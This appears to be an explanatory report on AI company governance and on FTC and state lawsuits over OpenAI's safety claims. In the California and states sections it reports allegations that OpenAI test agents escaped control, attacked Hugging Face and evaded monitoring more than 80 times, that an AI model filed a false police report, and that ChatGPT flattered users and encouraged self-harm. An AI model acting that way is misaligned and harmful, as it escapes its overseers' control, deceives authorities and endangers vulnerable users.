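If Amodei wants the delay, he will probably get it, even if investors are furious. Investors can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders, and the public benefit purpose gives the directors a good defence in court. If he and Daniela Amodei both vote for the delay, four of the other five directors would have to vote to cancel it. At least two of those four would be directors chosen by the Trust alone.

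The structure works less well if Amodei wants to release a model that the Trust thinks is too dangerous. The Trust can't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust could demand an outside review, but a bad review wouldn't stop the release. The Trust could also replace its three directors with people who shared its view, but they would still be one vote short.

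The seventh director would then decide. If that director sided with the Trust's three, the board could order the delay by four votes to three and dismiss Amodei if he refused. If the seventh director sided with the founders' three, the release would go ahead, and the Trust could not remove that director without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

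Anthropic's governance therefore protects a cautious chief executive from shareholders far better than it protects the public from an incautious one. That protection is useful, because investors at most companies could make such a delay very uncomfortable. But safety still depends on the founders' judgement, as it did before the company created its share classes. If the founders, the board and the Trust all favoured a release, only a government could stop it, as the Commerce Department stopped access to Fable 5 in June.

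Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced a pause on releasing new advanced models, a delay that management wanted. Investors did not obviously punish it. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the shares about 45% above the offer price on December 4, but that was only four days after the announcement, and a long pause would be a harder test. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

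### How OpenAI and Alphabet differ

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. It adopted this structure in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Alphabet is a conventional corporation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must consider | Shareholders, people affected and the stated purpose | The same, but only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders' interests |
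| Who chooses the board | The Trust fills three seats and nominates for a fourth; shareholders elect three | The foundation | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders |
| Can a mission body stop a release? | No | Yes, through a foundation committee | There isn't one |

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives more power to force a delay that management doesn't want than Anthropic's does. The OpenAI foundation's safety and security committee, unlike Anthropic's Trust, can order the company to hold back a model, and directors are not allowed to weigh that decision against profits.

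However, the foundation is less independent than the Trust in other ways. It held about 26% of OpenAI's shares when the structure took effect, so it gains when the company's value rises, and nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. A committee of the same people may be slow to overrule decisions they have already approved. A paper that Fortune described in June judged Anthropic's structure better overall, but found that neither company had resolved the tension between mission and money.

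Alphabet's directors could order the same three-month delay. US courts give directors wide freedom in business decisions, and a board could easily argue that a disaster would be worse for shareholders than a late product. The public benefit form makes more difference when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis cites Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one.

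Founders keep control at other companies too. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value the shares less. If it did, Anthropic still found enough other buyers to sell more shares than planned, at a price above its range.

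OpenAI's structure may change. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

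## When safety claims go to court: the FTC inquiry and the states' suits against OpenAI

Parents who let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI called it safe have to rely on consumer-protection law, whereas investors who lose money because of a misleading prospectus can sue under securities law. In 2026, officials began using consumer-protection law on these parents' behalf. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal version, opened an inquiry into several AI companies, and by mid-November at least eleven states had sued OpenAI.

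### When a safety claim is deceptive

Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. For example, a toymaker that truthfully advertises non-toxic paint, but doesn't mention that the wheels come off and can choke a toddler, would mislead a reasonable parent about the toy's safety.

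The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. It presumes that claims about health and safety are material, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. If a claim is aimed at teenagers, the FTC considers how an ordinary teenager would understand it. Every state has a similar law, though the details differ.

Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is mostly exempt. No reasonable diner thinks "the best pizza in town" reports the result of a survey.

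OpenAI's 2023 web page on GPT-4 said that, in internal tests, the model was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5. This is a factual claim, and the FTC could ask for the test results. If they showed a drop of only 60%, the claim would be false. Even an accurate figure might mislead, because it is relative. If GPT-3.5 had answered 500 of 1,000 forbidden requests (an invented number), GPT-4 would still have answered 90. A school might wrongly take the sentence to mean that GPT-4 almost never answered such requests, and a court would have to decide whether that reading was reasonable. The claim would almost certainly be material to a school choosing a chatbot.

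OpenAI's general safety page has described AI's potential to "make life better for everyone, which means making it safe for everyone". A court would probably treat this as puffery because it expresses a hope without specifying a product, test or date.

The word "safe" on its own is harder to classify, and much of the states' case depends on it. Buyers of a "safe" car assume that the manufacturer isn't hiding reports of failing brakes, even though they don't expect that no one will ever die in one. Understood that way, "ChatGPT is safe" is partly a claim about what OpenAI knew, which a court could check against the company's internal records.

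### Earlier FTC cases over AI claims

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general writing, little better than chance. The final order, issued in August 2025, imposed no fine, but it required Workado to notify customers about the case and bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

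Evolv Technologies sold AI security scanners to schools and said the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that they had missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled and agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Both cases were about what a product did for its buyers, which a tester could measure. The penalties were light because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large fines if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order about its privacy promises. A first order might therefore cost an AI company little at the time but make the company's later safety claims much riskier.

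### What the FTC has confirmed

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that two weeks after that confirmation, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies for information about potential consumer-protection violations. The agency declined to comment further.

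The other details come from an unnamed person who spoke to Axios. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands went out on October 14 and are more than 50 pages each. In them, the FTC asks for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The person also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and would later send demands to outside AI organisations.

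The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC will compare what the companies said with what happened. That is an inference, since a demand for documents isn't an accusation and investigators would want to see the advertising in almost any consumer case.

The FTC could also treat the incidents as unfair practices. It would then have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. An unfairness claim might suit the hacking incidents better than a deception claim. A patient whose records were in a database that a test model broke into may never have seen an OpenAI advertisement, and could not have prevented the break-in.

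Curi notes that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the government's AI task force. He will therefore be familiar with what companies tell the public about their progress on the White House accord, and his agency could challenge a false statement.

### The eight states' complaints

Also on October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Eight suits therefore don't mean that eight separate investigations reached the same conclusion. But the courts will apply different state laws, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

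Six of the eight had already written to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face hack. In that August letter, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) complained of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". The October suits cover both the hack and what ChatGPT allegedly tells its users, especially teenagers.

In a 73-page complaint, Arkansas accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teens while knowing of serious risks (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

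| What OpenAI allegedly led people to believe | What the states say happened | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe | It encouraged suicide, fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence | Records of what OpenAI knew, and when |
| It is suitable for teens | It encouraged them to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents | Tests with teenagers' accounts, and OpenAI's own research |
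| It undergoes adequate safety testing | OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, and its agents escaped during tests | Test records, compared with what OpenAI published |

Terrible conversations don't by themselves prove that OpenAI deceived anyone. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a chatbot each week and one in a million goes badly wrong (both numbers are invented). That would be 1,000 bad conversations a week, enough to fill a complaint against even a careful company. The states' case would be much stronger if they could show that OpenAI knew roughly how often such conversations happened and didn't disclose it while advertising the product as safe.

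The allegation about testing depends on OpenAI's exact words. Whether testing was "adequate" is a matter of judgement, but a claim that OpenAI ran a particular test before release would be false if it had skipped that test.

Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, another $10,000 for each one that harmed an older or disabled person, refunds for users, and damages. In the eight suits, the states also want OpenAI to delete data and change how ChatGPT works. According to Stan, Arkansas is also asking for a halt to tests of OpenAI's most advanced models, which would last until outside monitors had found the safeguards effective. Another request is for a ban on self-improving models, which the company could lift only by showing that such models would act in line with human values.

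The last request would be the most expensive for OpenAI, and it looks like the hardest to win. Judges usually fit an order to the violation they have found. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled parents, a fitting order would cover its advertising and its product for teens, not its research. Experts also have no agreed test of whether a model will act in line with human values, so a ban with that condition might never end.

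### Deceptive words and harmful design

The states also object to ChatGPT's design. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they say OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which earned users' trust. That complaint would still apply if OpenAI had never advertised. If the suits were only about deception, OpenAI could in principle answer them by warning parents that ChatGPT sometimes encourages self-harm, without changing the product.

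Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June, separated the two kinds of claim more clearly. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that it runs to more than 80 pages. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, which concern what OpenAI said, and negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, which can succeed without a false statement. The same facts can support both kinds of claim. For example, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs describes ChatGPT as "a tool that feigns human compassion" to collect children's data. A court could treat that as a design fault, or as something OpenAI should have told parents.

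The eight states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, though they also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces the strategy to New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, which the state argued Meta knew was false. In August, a judge added $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million. At Arkansas's rate of $10,000 per violation, a $375 million penalty would require 37,500 violations. Because ChatGPT is so popular, the size of any penalty may depend mostly on whether the court counts each advertisement, user or conversation as a violation.

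Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in late October over harmful advice and a chatbot it called addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. More states may sue, as Platformer reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI.

### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It also says no system can be perfect. In August, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, all the states' allegations may predate that version.

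If so, the new protections could persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, but they can't make an earlier statement true. OpenAI also has to defend its claims about the new protections. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the teen protections don't work as intended. "Industry-leading" is probably puffery, but a specific promise that a filter reduces teenagers' exposure to self-harm content is not.

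OpenAI also gave some figures and rules, which Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports. They are easier to check, but a reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from them:

- Teens spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. If 95 teenagers each used it for five minutes and five used it for three hours, the average would be 13.75 minutes. The states are worried about the five.
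- Nearly nine in ten teens who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Some of them may also use it as a friend.
- Users under 18 need a parent's permission. A reasonable parent might assume that OpenAI checks for it, but Arkansas alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks.

Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that the people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards. The first two arguments are more useful against the claims about design than against those about advertising. The US Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, even if it protects a chatbot's replies. A user's earlier troubles are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the harm, but a state may not need to prove that it did to show that an advertisement was deceptive.

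### California's suit over testing

California sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The case centres on the Hugging Face hack and on what OpenAI said about testing its models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight, in secure environments. Yet hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

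This evidence is damaging if OpenAI promised constant oversight, especially as the company has already admitted gaps in its monitoring. A promise of only "robust" monitoring would be easier to defend, since a robust system can still miss something.

Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (*Wall Street Journal*) that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the hack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth first.

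OpenAI could also argue that statements about its internal testing don't matter to consumers. A student who uses ChatGPT for essays probably didn't choose it because of the security of OpenAI's test environments. A company about to connect OpenAI's agents to its own network might care a lot, so California's case could be stronger for business customers than for the public. The state's public nuisance claim avoids this problem because it is based on the danger rather than the advertising. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on a purchase either, but the title page of the complaint cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

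Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits had filed a broader suit. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One of its examples is an AI model submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. The non-profits want court orders rather than money. Private plaintiffs under this California law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that weren't hacked.

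### More accurate claims, or fewer of them

Fear of liability could make a company's safety claims vaguer instead of more accurate. Suppose a company finds that its teen filter misses one in ten conversations about self-harm. Publishing the figure would inform parents, but lawyers could quote it as proof that the company knew about the problem. If the company hides the figure and advertises the product as "safe for teens", it risks a suit for deception. If it advertises only its "industry-leading" protections, it may avoid both problems, but it tells parents almost nothing.

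There is some evidence of this danger. The California Attorney General uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company knew the risk, and quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should warn less and discourage its staff from speaking. California also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. That is one side's account, and a company already under investigation has other reasons to withhold documents.

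There is also evidence that OpenAI still discusses its AI's problems publicly. After the eight states sued, it said it would continue to share details of cases in which its AI misbehaved. In September, three months after Florida's suit, it expanded the caveats in the GPT-6 Astra system card. The lawsuits may not have influenced either decision, since the hack had already put OpenAI under pressure to explain itself.

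A company that stayed silent could still face claims about design and public nuisance, and a jury might be harder on it if it knew of a danger and told nobody. Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53, also limit how much a large developer can leave out. Private suits add to the pressure on OpenAI. The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury and state suits against the company.

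Consumer-protection law works best on claims about what has already happened with a product people use. It is much less suited to predictions about catastrophe, partly because a fine after the disaster would be of little use. Idaho's complaint, as quoted in Fortune, calls civilisational collapse "a plausible threat", but no court can test that the way the FTC tested Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. If a company sincerely says it expects its safeguards to contain a future model, and has some basis for saying so, the statement may not be deceptive even if it turns out to be disastrously wrong.

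But companies also describe what they are doing now about catastrophic risk. A company that says it monitors every test run, or that its test models can't reach the internet, is making a factual claim, which investigators can check against its records before anything goes wrong.
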